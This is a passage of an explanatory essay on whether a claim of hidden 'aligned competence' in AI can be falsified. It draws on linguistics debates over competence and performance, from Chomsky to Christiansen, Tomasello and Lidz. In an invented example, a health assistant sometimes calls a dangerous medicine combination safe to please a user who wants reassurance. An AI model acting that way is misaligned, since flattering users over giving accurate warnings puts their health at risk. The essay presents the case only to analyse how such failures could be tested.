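# Can a claim of hidden aligned competence be tested? The performance-error excuse in definitions of AI alignment

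## Competence, performance and the question for AI alignment

In linguistics, competence is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion, when tiredness or interruptions may affect it. Noam Chomsky, the founder of generative grammar (the study of language as a system of explicit rules that produce its sentences), made the distinction standard in 1965. It lets linguists say that someone knows a rule of English perfectly well but still breaks it in conversation.

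AI developers can make a claim of the same form. Roughly, an AI system is aligned when it does what its users and developers legitimately want. If a system gives a harmful answer, its developer may agree that the answer was bad but still hold that the system is aligned, because something lasting inside it is as it should be and the answer was a slip. Could anyone find out that this claim is false? Linguists have argued over an excuse of the same kind for about sixty years, so their case is a good place to start.

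### Chomsky's distinction

Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as the actual use of language in real situations. He began from an ideal speaker-listener who lives in a community where everyone talks alike, knows the language perfectly, and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction, shifts of attention or mistakes. Performance would directly reflect competence only for this ideal speaker. Real speakers make many false starts and change plan mid-sentence, so Chomsky argued that linguists, like children learning to speak, have to work out the rules from imperfect speech.

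Competence in this sense need not be conscious. Speakers may be unable to state the rules they follow, and what they report about their own knowledge may be wrong. A grammar assigns structures to sentences but does not specify how a person produces or understands them. Explaining that requires a theory of performance, in which competence is one factor among several. Chomsky treats observed speech and speakers' judgements of sentences as evidence about competence, which is his object of study.

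### A grammatical sentence that hardly anyone can follow

A relative clause can go in the middle of "The dog ran away" to give "The dog that the cat chased ran away." The new clause has its own noun, "the cat", which can also take a relative clause, giving "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away." Linguists call this sentence doubly centre-embedded, because one clause sits in the middle of a second, which sits in the middle of a third.

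In *The language faculty that wasn't*, the psychologists Christiansen and Chater (2015) compare this doubly embedded sentence with "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away," which has the same number of words and roughly the same meaning. The mouse-first version is easy to read, but most readers get stuck on the dog-first version. In the experiments they list, people read doubly embedded sentences aloud as if they were lists of random words, had trouble memorizing and paraphrasing them, and judged them ungrammatical. Studies of text collections in seven European languages found almost none in speech.

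So why call the sentence grammatical at all? The philosopher Collins (2023), in *Generative linguistics*, gives the reason in miniature with two simplified rules, where NP stands for a noun phrase, N for a noun, RC for a relative clause and VP for a verb phrase:

NP → N RC

RC → NP VP

A noun phrase can consist of a noun and a relative clause, and a relative clause can consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The noun phrase inside the relative clause can therefore contain another relative clause, and neither rule limits how many times this can happen. To allow the sentence with the cat but ban the one with the mouse, a linguist would have to add a condition that counts levels, and that condition would make no difference to any sentence people ordinarily use. Collins concludes that the limit comes from how the rules are applied. Christiansen and Chater disagree. They think people learn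 a limited skill from the sentences they encounter, with no unlimited rule underlying it.

Chomsky distinguished acceptability, which belongs to performance, from grammaticalness, which belongs to competence. A sentence is acceptable if people find it natural and understand it at once, without paper and pencil, and grammatical if it follows the rules of the grammar. His doubly embedded example, about a man whom a boy pointed out, is highly grammatical but not very acceptable, which he attributed to finite memory.

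A limit on memory predicts that readers will have trouble with the hard sentence but not the easy one, which is what they report. In the easy sentence each clause follows on from the last, so the reader need not hold anything open. In the hard one the reader has to remember that the dog still needs a verb while reading about the cat, and then that the cat needs one too while reading about the mouse. Chomsky could cite a mathematical result that an ideal device with bounded memory can process clauses that branch to one side without limit, but nested clauses eventually exceed its capacity. He also suspected that a phrase nested inside another *of the same type* is harder still, and he saw that bounded memory alone would not explain this. To explain it he had to add an assumption, which he offered as a plausible guess, that the mind has trouble starting a procedure while it is still running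 that same procedure.

The cause is still in dispute. Häussler and Bader (2015), in *An interference account of the missing-VP effect*, propose competition between similar items in memory, whereas the older explanation was a shortage of memory capacity. They start from sentences like "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack," which has no verb for what the nurse did. Readers often fail to notice that the verb is missing, and in some experiments they processed such sentences more easily than complete ones. Acceptability can therefore mislead, because people accept some sentences that the rules forbid and reject others that the rules allow.

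Collins leans toward a different explanation from Janet Fodor and colleagues, which is that most doubly embedded sentences don't divide into balanced spoken chunks. Depth alone doesn't make a sentence incomprehensible. Readers can follow "The reporter who everyone that I met trusts said the president won't resign yet," an example with the same two levels of embedding that Häussler and Bader take from the psychologist Thomas Bever. This supports the claim that the rules permit the structure and something else interferes with understanding it. It also means that "memory" was a hypothesis about what interferes, and it could be wrong without refuting the claim about competence.

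### Why a science describes conditions that never occur

An ideal speaker-listener, like a frictionless surface, doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes idealization as deliberate simplification or distortion that makes something complicated easier to handle. Galileo's study of motion is the standard example. He asks the reader to imagine a particle sent along a level plane with no friction, in a discussion of projectiles reproduced in the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Projectiles*. The simplification is useful because real motions differ in the air, the surface and the shape of the body, and scientists who tried to describe each one in full would never arrive at a law.

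With the hindrances set aside, a law appears. The distance *d* that a body covers as it falls or rolls down a slope from rest grows with the square of the time *t*:

d ∝ t²

A falling body covers a twenty-fifth of the distance in a fifth of the time, whatever its mass. Collins stresses that Galileo then put the hindrances back, explaining an actual fall as the lawful motion combined with air, friction and the rest. Galileo compared the scientist to someone calculating quantities of sugar or wool, who has to deduct the boxes and packing and therefore needs to know how much they weigh.

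According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed that for conclusions about an ideal case to carry over to real ones, the real behaviour must get closer to the ideal behaviour as the real conditions get closer to the ideal. For example, a model of motion on a rink may treat the ice as frictionless, although real ice has a little friction. If people smoothed the ice further and pucks did not slide any farther, the model would be a poor guide to how pucks move. The condition fails for systems whose behaviour at the limit differs from their behaviour anywhere near it, and for models with distortions that nobody can remove without wrecking the model.

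Chomsky claims that this style of explanation is legitimate in linguistics. Allott, Lohndal and Rey (2021) defend him in *Chomsky's "Galilean" Explanatory Style*, pointing out that physicists did not get their laws of motion by surveying leaves in the wind. Laymon's condition gives a mixed result for embedded sentences. Collins argues that readers reach a precise interpretation once they are shown where the clauses begin and end, as one would expect if they had the knowledge all along. However, Christiansen and Chater cite experiments in which training or helpful cues from meaning improved people's performance only a little.

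There is also a difference between the two sciences, and Collins is candid about it. The period *T* of an ideal pendulum depends only on its length *l* and on gravity *g*:

T = 2π√(l/g)

An ideal pendulum is still a pendulum, and the formula describes what it would do. But a speaker reduced to grammar alone could not speak, so a grammar by itself predicts no utterance. To get a prediction, the linguist has to add assumptions about memory, attention, rhythm and whatever else goes into talking, and any of those assumptions may be at fault when the prediction fails.

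### What a failed prediction refutes

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it, but no observation could contradict "Swans have whatever colour they have". The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of science. According to *Karl Popper on the Web*, he held that science should admit only hypotheses that observation could refute, and that scientists should then try hard to refute them.

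In practice the swan is too simple. Mayer (2012) uses the planet Uranus to show why. Astronomers calculated its orbit from Newton's laws, and Uranus did not keep to it. But the calculation had a second ingredient, a list of the known planets, whose gravity also pulls on Uranus. Write *N* for Newton's laws, *P* for the assumption that the list was complete, and *U* for the predicted orbit. The reasoning then runs:

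1. If *N* and *P* are both true, then *U*.
2. Not *U*.
3. Therefore *N* is false, or *P* is false, or both are.

Logic alone supports no conclusion beyond line 3. *P* is an auxiliary assumption, a claim the theory needs before it predicts anything specific. When a prediction fails, a defender of the theory can always reject *P* instead of the theory. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

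The astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. This was a very good excuse, because the deviations indicated where such a planet had to be. Observers looked there and found Neptune. The astronomers could instead have supposed that an undetectable influence disturbs Uranus whenever its position differs from the prediction. That would have protected Newton's laws equally well, whatever orbit Uranus followed. Such an explanation is ad hoc, meaning that it is added after a failure and yields no new prediction. Popper called such a move an "immunizing stratagem".

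Performance errors could in principle be of either sort. The memory explanation of the dog sentence resembles Neptune at least in that it indicates which sentences should be hard. Critics of generative linguistics suspect that much else in the field is closer to the undetectable influence. In *Linguistics and the explanatory economy*, Dupre (2019) calls this worry about too much distance between data and theory long-standing.

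### Two ways to call a system aligned, and an invented case

Someone who calls an AI system aligned may mean that its answers and actions are always or nearly always the ones that users and developers legitimately want. Definitions based on outputs vary, but under any of them a bad output counts directly against the claim, and testers can estimate the rate of bad outputs by running the system many times.

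Or they may be talking about something behind the outputs, such as the system's acquired aims, its values, or a lasting disposition to be honest or careful. We can call this its aligned competence. There is decent reason to care about it, because testers can try only a small part of the situations a system will meet. In untried situations, a system that gives good answers because it has the right aims should be safer than one that gives them only because it hasn't yet met a situation that would lead it to do otherwise. But a claim about aligned competence, like a grammar, predicts outputs only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about what might interfere.

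In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant answers questions about health. When a user asks in a short conversation about two common medicines that are dangerous together, the assistant warns against taking both. Testers then run 100 long conversations in which the user plainly wants reassurance. The assistant still gives the warning in 90 of them, but calls the combination safe in the other 10.

The developer says that the assistant aims to keep the user from harm, but that the length of the conversation confused it in those 10 runs. A critic says that the assistant has learned to please people. In short conversations with no pressure, a correct warning displeases nobody, so both aims lead to the same answer. In the long ones the aims conflict, and the assistant sometimes pleases the user instead of giving the correct warning.

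The developer and the critic both accept the 10 wrong answers, and their dispute has the same form as the one over Uranus. The assumptions that the assistant has aligned competence and that nothing interfered together predict a warning, but the assistant gave none. The developer concludes that something interfered, while the critic concludes that the assistant lacks aligned competence. So far, both responses are logically possible. The 90 correct answers don't settle the dispute, because the developer will take them as the competence showing through and the critic will reply that the pressure was not always strong enough. The long conversations also differed from the short ones in both their length and the user's wish for reassurance, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

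The developer may well be right, since long conversations might confuse an assistant just as nested clauses confuse a reader. But "confuses it" is so far much vaguer than "exceeds its memory". It doesn't specify how long is too long, what mistakes confusion should produce, or what should happen once somebody removes the cause. Without those details, the developer could give the same explanation for 10 wrong answers in 100, for 60, or for a wrong answer in the next short conversation, and it is unclear what could show the developer wrong.

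## The charge from usage-based and connectionist linguistics

Critics of generative grammar have long complained that no result could show its practitioners wrong, and one might make a similar complaint about the developer of the health assistant. The criticism comes mainly from usage-based linguists and connectionists. Usage-based linguists hold that people build up grammar from the language they hear and use, through general mental abilities such as memory and analogy. Connectionists model mental abilities with networks of simple units that learn from examples and store no rules. Critics in both groups reject universal grammar, the inborn knowledge of language that Chomsky and his followers attribute to every child.

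Usage-based and connectionist critics make three complaints. One is that nothing could refute an appeal to performance errors. Another is that generative linguists appeal to performance when people fail a test but not when they pass it. Some critics also say that there is no hidden competence for the appeal to defend, because people's behaviour can be explained without one. Any of these complaints could be true without the others, and each depends on different evidence.

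### An excuse that fits any result

The psychologists Ibbotson and Tomasello made the complaint about refutation to general readers in 2016, in Scientific American's *Evidence Rebuts Chomsky’s Theory of Language Learning*. Their main evidence comes from children's questions. On most generative accounts, they write, a child forms "What did you lose?" by a rule that orders categories of words, with a question word first, then an auxiliary verb such as "did" or "can", then the subject, then the main verb. If so, children at a given stage should make similar errors with all question words. But young children say "Why he can't come?", with the subject and auxiliary in the wrong order, at the same stage as they correctly say "What does he want?" In experiments, children did best with particular combinations of question word and auxiliary, often the ones they had most experience of.

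Defenders of universal grammar mostly answer that the children know the rule, but that immature memory, attention or social skills keep it from showing. Ibbotson and Tomasello call this answer "pretty much unfalsifiable". Chomsky and his co-authors proposed in 2002 that universal grammar consists only of recursion, the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same type, but Pirahã, an Amazonian language, seems to lack it. Some defenders replied that humans can have the capacity for recursion even if a language doesn't use it, just as people who cook without salt can still taste it. Ibbotson and Tomasello have a similar objection to this reply.

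The objection is fair against the answer as Ibbotson and Tomasello report it, because "immature memory" doesn't explain why memory should fail for one four-word question and not for another. But a defender could suggest more specifically that the negative in "can't" overloads the child. If so, children should do better with "Why can he come?" than with "Why can't he come?", and the explanation would be wrong if they didn't. The linguist Jeffrey Lidz has replied that researchers do test explanations of this kind.

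There is also a tension between calling part of a theory unfalsifiable and concluding, as Ibbotson and Tomasello do, that the theory is "plain wrong". They are probably best read as arguing that the theory makes a false prediction about children's questions without the excuse and no prediction with it. A defender can escape this dilemma by finding an excuse that predicts which questions children will get wrong.

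Christiansen's doctoral thesis, *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds* (1994), made the connectionist case. It quotes Chomsky on what to do when an experiment contradicts a grammar combined with a theory of how people process sentences. Chomsky thought it a mistake to conclude that the grammar must change, because linguists have separate evidence for the grammar and no reason to believe the processing theory. The astronomers made the same choice over Uranus. Christiansen objects that linguists who keep grammar independent of processing can protect the grammar this way every time, even if they take the moderate position that facts about processing put some constraints on it.

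By itself this is only the Duhem-Quine thesis, and it applies to Christiansen's theories too. His historical examples are more damaging. In 1957 Chomsky suggested that ungrammatical sentences could be identified by whether people read them aloud with the intonation of a list of unrelated words. In 1962 the psychologist George Miller found that people read multiply embedded sentences that way. According to Christiansen, Chomsky then dropped the test, and by 1965 he was writing that linguists were unlikely ever to find an operational criterion of grammaticalness.

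Another of Christiansen's examples shows that an explanation by performance can be tested and refuted. Some researchers proposed that readers process a sentence through a moving window about six words wide, and that embedded sentences are hard because the verb lies outside the window when the reader needs it. But "Boys girls cats bite see fall" has only six words, and people find it as hard as longer sentences of the same kind. (It means that cats bite girls, those girls see boys, and those boys fall.) Defenders of the unlimited grammar did not give it up. Others proposed a limit on the number of unfinished phrases a reader can store, and Christiansen complains that they chose the limit to match the human results. So each excuse may be refutable, but the claim of competence survives as long as somebody can think of a new excuse.

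### Different standards for success and failure

In *Grammatical competence is not a psychologically valid construct* (2004), the developmental psychologist Patricia Brooks observes that supporters of universal grammar usually take children's near-perfect performance on a task as proof of adult competence, but that they blame poor performance on the design of the experiment or limits on working memory.

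This matters even if every excuse is testable. In an invented experiment, a child hears sentences about a dog and a cat and has to show with toys which animal acts on the other. A child who understands nothing and guesses will get about 50 out of 100 right. If the experimenter counts the correct answers as signs of competence and excuses the wrong ones, they will wrongly conclude that the child knows English grammar. Children can also produce correct sentences by repeating phrases they have heard from adults, so successes need explaining as much as failures do.

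Some asymmetry is still reasonable. Tiredness, shyness or a confusing question can spoil a child's answer, but they won't make a child who doesn't understand a complicated sentence interpret it correctly again and again. The generative linguists Stephen Crain and Rosalind Thornton relied on this in their 1998 book on how to study children's grammar. According to Drozd's *Learnability and linguistic performance* (2004), they held that even young children know the constraints of universal grammar but do poorly in some experiments because of demands unrelated to language, such as planning a complicated response or working out what a test sentence takes for granted. Crain and Thornton therefore designed experiments that reduced these demands.

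They also tried to stop researchers from inventing processing excuses after the fact. According to Brooks, they assumed that children and adults process language with identical mechanisms, so that performance directly reflects competence. Anyone who accepts this cannot attribute a child's error to a smaller working memory. On a properly constructed task, children should do as well as adults, except where the theory of grammar itself predicts a difference, for example because part of the grammar matures later.

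This was a real concession, because it gave up the most convenient excuse in the field. But the words "properly constructed" left room for another, since a researcher can decide that the task was too demanding if children still do worse than adults. Theakston (2004), in *The Modularity Matching model*, reports Drozd's objection that Crain and Thornton's model lacks predictive power. Kidd (2004), in *Grammars, parsers, and language acquisition*, calls the assumption that processing stays the same from childhood on "tenuous". Brooks doubts it too, since children's behaviour surely differs from adults' in ways that seem unpredictable. Crain and Thornton could have answered much of this criticism by deciding what made a task fair before they saw any results.

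Christiansen also finds a double standard in how linguists treat adults' judgements of sentences. Linguists collect these judgements in the same way, but accept some as facts about competence and dismiss others as effects of performance. When people judge doubly embedded sentences to be ungrammatical, linguists dismiss the judgement as an effect of performance. Yet most linguists treat subjacency, a restriction on how far a phrase can move within a sentence, as part of the grammar, although it too could be a limit on processing. Christiansen quotes Kenneth Church, who built computer models of sentence processing and admitted that there was no proof of either classification.

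Linguists do have an answer for embedding. Collins points out that his two rules would need an extra condition to ban the deep clauses. This gives a reason to overrule the judgements that doesn't depend on wanting the grammar to be right. But the argument is from simplicity, and it has force only if people have such rules.

### Whether children need a hidden grammar

In *Do young children have adult syntactic competence?*, Tomasello (2000) argued that children start without an adult grammar. He opposed the "continuity assumption", the practice of using an adult grammar to describe young children's speech. Two-year-olds' sentences are mostly correct, but Tomasello explained this by proposing that children first learn separate patterns for particular words, such as "Where's the ___?", and only later draw general rules from them.

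Ordinary speech can't settle the matter, because a child who says a correct sentence may have heard it before. Experimenters therefore invent verbs. In one experiment by Tomasello and Brooks, a child watched a character do something to a sock and heard "The sock is tamming," an intransitive sentence, meaning that its verb has no object. The child then watched a dog do the same thing to a new character, and the experimenter asked, "What is the doggie doing?" The question invites a transitive answer, one with an object, such as "He's tamming the car." A child who knows in general how English verbs work could give that answer without ever having heard "tam" used with an object.

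Very few did. The table shows these results and those of two other experiments, in which children first heard the new verb in a command or as a name for the action.

| What the children first heard | Age | Children who used the verb with an object |
|---|---|---|
| "The sock is tamming" | 2 years | 6% |
| "The sock is tamming" | 2 years 6 months | 19% |
| "Tam, Anna!" | 2 years | 6% |
| "Tam, Anna!" | 2 years 6 months | 13% |
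| "Tam, Anna!" | 3 years | 38% |
| "This is called gorping" | 2 years 9 months | 10% |
| "This is called gorping" | 3 years 8 months | 80% |

Tomasello gave evidence against the obvious performance explanations. Shyness about using a new word in a new way seems unlikely, because even younger children did so freely with new nouns. Nearly all the children could also manage a transitive sentence with a new verb when they had first heard that verb in one. If they had the knowledge but had trouble getting it into speech, they should have done better at understanding. But when experimenters asked children to act out "The dog's tamming the cat" with toys, those under three did no better than they had at speaking.

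These controls count against the complaint that Tomasello later made with Ibbotson. If an experiment can rule out shyness or trouble with speaking as an explanation, then those explanations are falsifiable. The complaint can apply only to appeals to performance that don't specify a factor.

The psychologist Cynthia Fisher did not think that the experiments had ruled out enough. Fisher (2002), in *The role of abstract syntactic knowledge in language acquisition*, argued that Tomasello's interpretation depends on three questionable premises:

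1. Anyone with a firm grasp of the category "verb" would use a new verb in constructions they had never heard it in.
2. Only a lack of grammatical competence could make children treat one verb differently from another.
3. Children who hear a new verb while someone acts on an object always take the verb to mean causing something to happen.

English verbs illustrate the objection to the first premise. "The rabbit disappeared" is correct, but "He disappeared the rabbit" is not, so a child might fully understand verbs in general and still wait to hear which sentences a particular verb allows. The third premise fails if a child who hears "The sock is tamming" thinks "tam" describes something the sock does, as "fall" would.

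Tomasello and Abbot-Smith (2002), in *A tale of two theories*, answered each point. They said that in all but the earliest study, the experimenters chose meanings for which English allows both constructions. Children who don't yet know which verbs allow both still have grammar to learn, as Tomasello had claimed. In reply to the point about performance, they cited the experiments' controls but conceded that none was perfect. On meaning, they noted that other children who learned the same verbs for the same events in transitive sentences took them to be about causing. They admitted that the intransitive sentence might sometimes mislead a child, but said this could not explain the experiments with passives. "Ernie's getting meeked by the dog" mentions both participants, and young children still often failed to turn it into an active sentence.

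Other evidence fit their view less well. Children aged two years and four months usually copied an adult who used ungrammatical word order. But the same children produced sentences more readily when the order was normal, so they had some general sense of English word order. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith suggested that the children had a weak pattern for transitive sentences, strong enough for some tasks but not for others. In 2002 they still thought it an open question whether young two-year-olds could tell from word order who was acting on whom.

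Later experiments favour Fisher on this point. *On the Structure and Source of Individual Differences in Toddlers' Comprehension* describes four studies by Gertner and colleagues in which children of 21 and 25 months saw two videos side by side with the roles reversed and heard a sentence such as "The boy is gorping the girl." In all four studies, the children looked at the matching video more than chance would predict. Patterns tied to particular verbs do not easily explain this, since the children had never heard the verb before. Syrett (2022), in *Behavioral acquisition methods with preschool-age children*, likewise concludes from a range of experiments that children show sophisticated grammatical competence very early.

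So Tomasello probably underestimated what children under three know. But children might still have learned their general patterns quickly from what they heard, so universal grammar doesn't follow. Fisher, as Tomasello and Abbot-Smith point out, did not claim that children have adult competence from the start. Usage-based linguists now need to explain why children show knowledge when they look at videos that they don't show when they speak or move toys. Their explanation, that looking requires only a weak pattern while acting requires a strong one, has much the same form as a performance excuse. It is better than "immature memory" because Tomasello and Abbot-Smith tie a pattern's strength to how often, and with how many different verbs, a child has encountered it, and an experimenter can vary both.

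### Networks that fail where people fail

For adults, the best case for a hidden competence is the doubly embedded sentence. Connectionists have tried to reproduce readers' difficulty with it without assuming any unlimited rules. They typically use a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and tries to predict the next. Its internal state *h* after word number *t* depends on that word, *x*, and on its own state one word earlier:

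hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

*W* and *U* are sets of adjustable weights, and *f* keeps the activity of each unit within a fixed range. Training compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Because each state feeds into the next, the network carries some trace of every earlier word.

A conventional rule-based program can process "Boys girls cats bite see fall" by putting "boys", "girls" and "cats" on a pile and taking each off when its verb arrives, starting with "cats". The rules don't limit the pile's height, so a programmer who wants human-like failures has to add a limit. In a recurrent network, the traces of all three nouns share the same units, and each new word alters them. Deeper embedding makes it harder to recover which nouns still need a verb. This limit comes from the same weights that hold whatever the network has learned about the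 language, and the network has no separate, unlimited grammar that could have done better.

In his thesis, Christiansen tested such networks on small artificial languages adapted from the ones Chomsky had used in the 1950s to argue that no device with a fixed number of states could produce English. In one of these languages the second half of a string mirrors the first, as in *abba*, the pattern of centre-embedding. In another the second half repeats the first, as in *abab*, a pattern that occurs in Dutch, where the links between nouns and verbs cross. The networks' performance broke down with increasing depth much as people's does. The network in Christiansen and Chater's *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999) also reproduced the relative difficulty that people have with nested and crossed structures, and the greater ease of sentences in which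 each clause follows the last.

A match of this kind shows that an unlimited grammar is not necessary to produce the human pattern, but it doesn't show that people lack one. Showing that requires a case where the two accounts predict different things. Christiansen and MacDonald offered one in a 2009 paper, which the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography summarizes. Their network fitted data on German and Dutch sentences and led to new predictions, which four experiments with people supported. One result was that ability is limited even for the simpler structures that branch to one side, which bounded memory alone would not explain. Chomsky could still attribute the difficulty to some other factor, such as attention, but he would be explaining the result after Christiansen and MacDonald had predicted it.

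Defenders of competence reply that people get better at embedded sentences with practice, time and a pencil. Christiansen answers with an experiment by Miller and Stephen Isard, in which people memorized embedded sentences and strings of random words. Between the first and fifth attempts, recall of the random strings improved by about 100%, three times as much as recall of the embedded sentences. Nobody takes this as evidence of a hidden competence for random strings, so by the same reasoning, improvement on embedded sentences isn't evidence of a hidden competence either. Christiansen thinks that readers of a hard sentence stop processing it automatically and start to reason it out, as they do with "The horse raced past the barn fell." But the comparison with random strings is weaker than it looks, because memorizing words is different from working out who did what to whom. Christiansen also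 predicted that practice would help people understand ungrammatical sentences that all broke the rules in the same way, and testing this prediction would be fairer.

The generative linguists Trotzke and Bader, in *Against usage-based approaches to recursion*, replied with evidence from German. They took Christiansen and MacDonald's model to predict that depth of embedding has an effect beyond that of length. German speakers can leave a relative clause in the middle of a sentence or move it to the end. With two relative clauses this gives four arrangements, only one of which is doubly embedded. If double embedding posed a difficulty of its own, that arrangement should have had properties the others lacked. In a collection of German texts, it only combined the properties of the two arrangements with a single embedded clause. An experiment in which people judged sentences at speed supported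 the same conclusion. Trotzke and Bader conclude that embedding is hard only because it separates words that belong together.

This counts against one prediction of one network. It doesn't show that the grammar is unlimited, since a network might also do worse when words that belong together are far apart. But Trotzke and Bader specified an interfering factor and derived a prediction that could have failed, which is what Ibbotson and Tomasello say defenders of competence don't do.

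### If every excuse were testable

Even if generative linguists always did what Trotzke and Bader did, Brooks's complaint would stand as long as they looked for interfering factors only when people failed. Testing an excuse for a failure doesn't show whether a success came from copying. Tomasello's and Christiansen's complaint would also stand, because a claim about competence can be refutable and survive honest tests but still be unnecessary if an account without it predicts the same behaviour. Only evidence from cases where the rival accounts make different predictions, such as Gertner's or Trotzke and Bader's, can answer that complaint.

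The developer of the health assistant could be in the same position. Suppose the developer specifies how long a conversation must be to cause errors, and testers confirm it. A critic could still ask whether anyone had examined the 90 correct warnings as closely as the 10 wrong answers. The critic could also say that the assistant warns reliably in short conversations and less reliably in long ones, and that attributing to it an aim of protecting the user adds nothing to this description. To answer, the developer would need a situation where an assistant with that aim would act differently from one that had only learned to warn in familiar conversations, much as Tomasello and Brooks needed a verb that no child had heard.

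## Performance explanations that were put to the test

The linguist Jeffrey Lidz answered Ibbotson and Tomasello in two 2016 articles. He wrote *The Generative Death March, part 3. Whose death is it anyway?* for linguists, in Faculty of Language, and *Chomsky's Theory of Language Learning Dead?* for general readers, in Scientific American. He accepted that nobody can refute a vague claim about performance, but he blamed the vagueness and not the distinction between competence and performance. A linguist who explains a child's mistake by "immature memory" without a theory of how memory works needs a better theory of memory.

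Lidz's simplest example is his own typing. He knows how to spell "language", but when he types fast it sometimes comes out as "langauge". The left hand types the *g* and the *a*, and the right hand types the *u* between them, so at speed the *u* can come late. Nobody would conclude that he has stored the spelling as 80% one way and 20% the other. Lidz doesn't discuss how to check this explanation, but it is easy to do. If the error comes from his hands, he should make it less often when he types slowly and hardly ever with a pen. If he made it just as often with a pen, we could reasonably think he was unsure of the spelling.

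Spelling is an easy case because we can also ask Lidz to spell the word aloud. Speakers can't usually state the rules of their grammar, so linguists have to test performance explanations less directly. Lidz gives several examples of such tests, and research on missing verbs provides another.

### A plural noun near the verb

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" should have "is", because the subject is "the key". In speaking experiments, people say "are" in such sentences about 8% of the time, according to a figure Lidz credits to the psychologist Kay Bock. Readers who have to judge the sentence quickly often miss the error.

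Matt Wagers, Ellen Lau and Colin Phillips explained the readers' lapses by working memory, the short-term store that holds the parts of a sentence while a person reads it. At the verb, the reader has to retrieve a subject that came several words earlier, and this can go wrong. Researchers had evidence for this model of memory before anyone applied it to agreement, so Wagers and his colleagues couldn't simply shape it to fit the errors. Lidz adds that the model explains which errors people notice as well as which they miss. The explanation would have failed if readers had overlooked wrong verbs where the model predicted no trouble with memory.

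The evidence is slightly limited because the 8% comes from speaking, while the memory model Lidz cites is about reading. To explain the speakers' errors the same way, someone would still have to show that memory causes the same trouble when people talk.

A reader of Faculty of Language raised a different objection, that the competence itself may be imperfect. English speakers might have a network in their heads that gets this construction right 92% of the time and sometimes goes wrong because a plural noun is next to the verb. This is less silly than the idea of storing a spelling at 80%, because, like the performance explanation, it gives the nearby plural as the cause of the errors. The agreement errors are consistent with both views. They are evidence that a nearby plural interferes, but they don't show that there is a perfect rule for it to interfere with.

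### Children who keep their first interpretation

People interpret a sentence as they hear it. On hearing "Put the frog on the napkin in the box," listeners at first think the frog should go on the napkin, then realize that it is already on the napkin and should go in the box. Children have trouble with this second step, as their eye movements show, and they sometimes put the frog on the napkin. Patients with damage to the brain areas that hold back a response already under way have the same trouble, which suggests that the children's problem is with revising their first interpretation and not with grammar.

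Akira Omaki and his colleagues tested what this implies for a question with two meanings, "Where did Lizzie tell someone that she was going to catch butterflies?" "Where" can refer to the place where Lizzie told someone or the place where she was going to catch butterflies. In English "tell" comes first, so a child who interprets the question word by word and can't revise should answer about the telling. In Japanese the verb for "catch" comes first, so such a child should answer about the catching. When the researchers asked four-year-olds such questions, the children in each language strongly preferred the predicted answer.

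The comparison with Japanese makes this a good test. If English-speaking children had preferred the telling for some other reason, such as paying more attention to main clauses, Japanese children should have preferred it too, and that result would have counted against Omaki's explanation. However, both answers are correct, so the study explains a preference, not an error. It also doesn't show that the children's grammar allowed the meaning they didn't choose.

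Other experiments that Lidz describes come closer to showing this. "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" can mean that no horse jumped or that not every horse did. In 2000 Musolino, Crain and Thornton found that children, unlike adults, strongly prefer the first meaning. The children's grammar might have lacked the second. But when later researchers, including Lidz, changed conditions that had nothing to do with grammar, the children's interpretations changed too. If children had been unable to reach the second meaning under any conditions, the performance explanation would have been hard to defend.

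A usage-based linguist could accept all of these results. Children who had learned their grammar entirely from what they heard would still have to interpret sentences word by word, and could still have trouble revising their first interpretation.

### Memory scores and forbidden questions

English speakers reject "What do you wonder whether John bought?" even though they can work out what it is supposed to mean. Linguists call a clause such as "whether John bought" an island, because a question word can't move out of it. Most generative linguists think the grammar forbids such questions. Others, including Robert Kluender and Ivan Sag, have argued that these questions are unacceptable because they strain working memory.

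In this dispute, generative linguists, who usually defend performance explanations, argued against one. If islands overload memory, people with poorer memories should find island violations worse than others do. Jon Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips tested this in 2012. They compared several measures of people's working memory with how ungrammatical the same people judged island violations to be, and found no relation. Lidz called this result a "pretty simple falsification" of the memory explanation.

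Philip Hofmeister, Laura Staum Casasanto and Sag objected, and one of them repeated the objection in a comment on Faculty of Language. The commenter argued that Sprouse and his colleagues had not shown that their memory scores predicted the acceptability of any sentences, even sentences that differ in difficulty. If someone used skull size as a measure of memory and found that it didn't predict how people judged islands, this would be no reason to think that memory has nothing to do with islands.

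The objection is a good one, because the lack of a relation could mean either that memory isn't responsible for islands or that the scores didn't measure the kind of memory that matters. The astronomers who looked for Neptune would have had a similar problem if their telescope had been too weak to show a planet at that distance, since they would have seen nothing whether Neptune was there or not.

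Researchers can validate the memory scores by first testing them on sentences that both sides agree are hard to process. If people with low scores had special trouble with those sentences but judged islands just as everyone else did, the result for islands would count heavily against the memory explanation. If the scores predicted neither trouble with the hard sentences nor judgments of islands, we would learn very little from the experiment. A developer who claimed to have measured an AI assistant's confusion would have to validate the measure in the same way.

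The commenter also asked for a general method of telling effects of performance from effects of competence. The reply on the blog was that no general method exists, and that linguists should build explicit theories and argue about the evidence for each. That seems reasonable, but it means that the success of performance explanations for agreement errors or children's questions does not justify blaming performance in other cases.

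### The verb that English readers don't miss

Häussler and Bader describe an experiment that Edward Gibson and James Thomas published in 1999 on the missing-verb illusion, readers' tendency to overlook a missing verb in a doubly embedded sentence. One of the test sentences was a longer version of "The manuscript that the student who the catalog had confused was studying was missing a page." People rated the complexity of either the complete sentence or a version without one of its three verb phrases. Leaving out the first ("had confused") or the last ("was missing a page") made the ratings significantly worse. Leaving out the middle one ("was studying") made no significant difference, although that version was just as ungrammatical.

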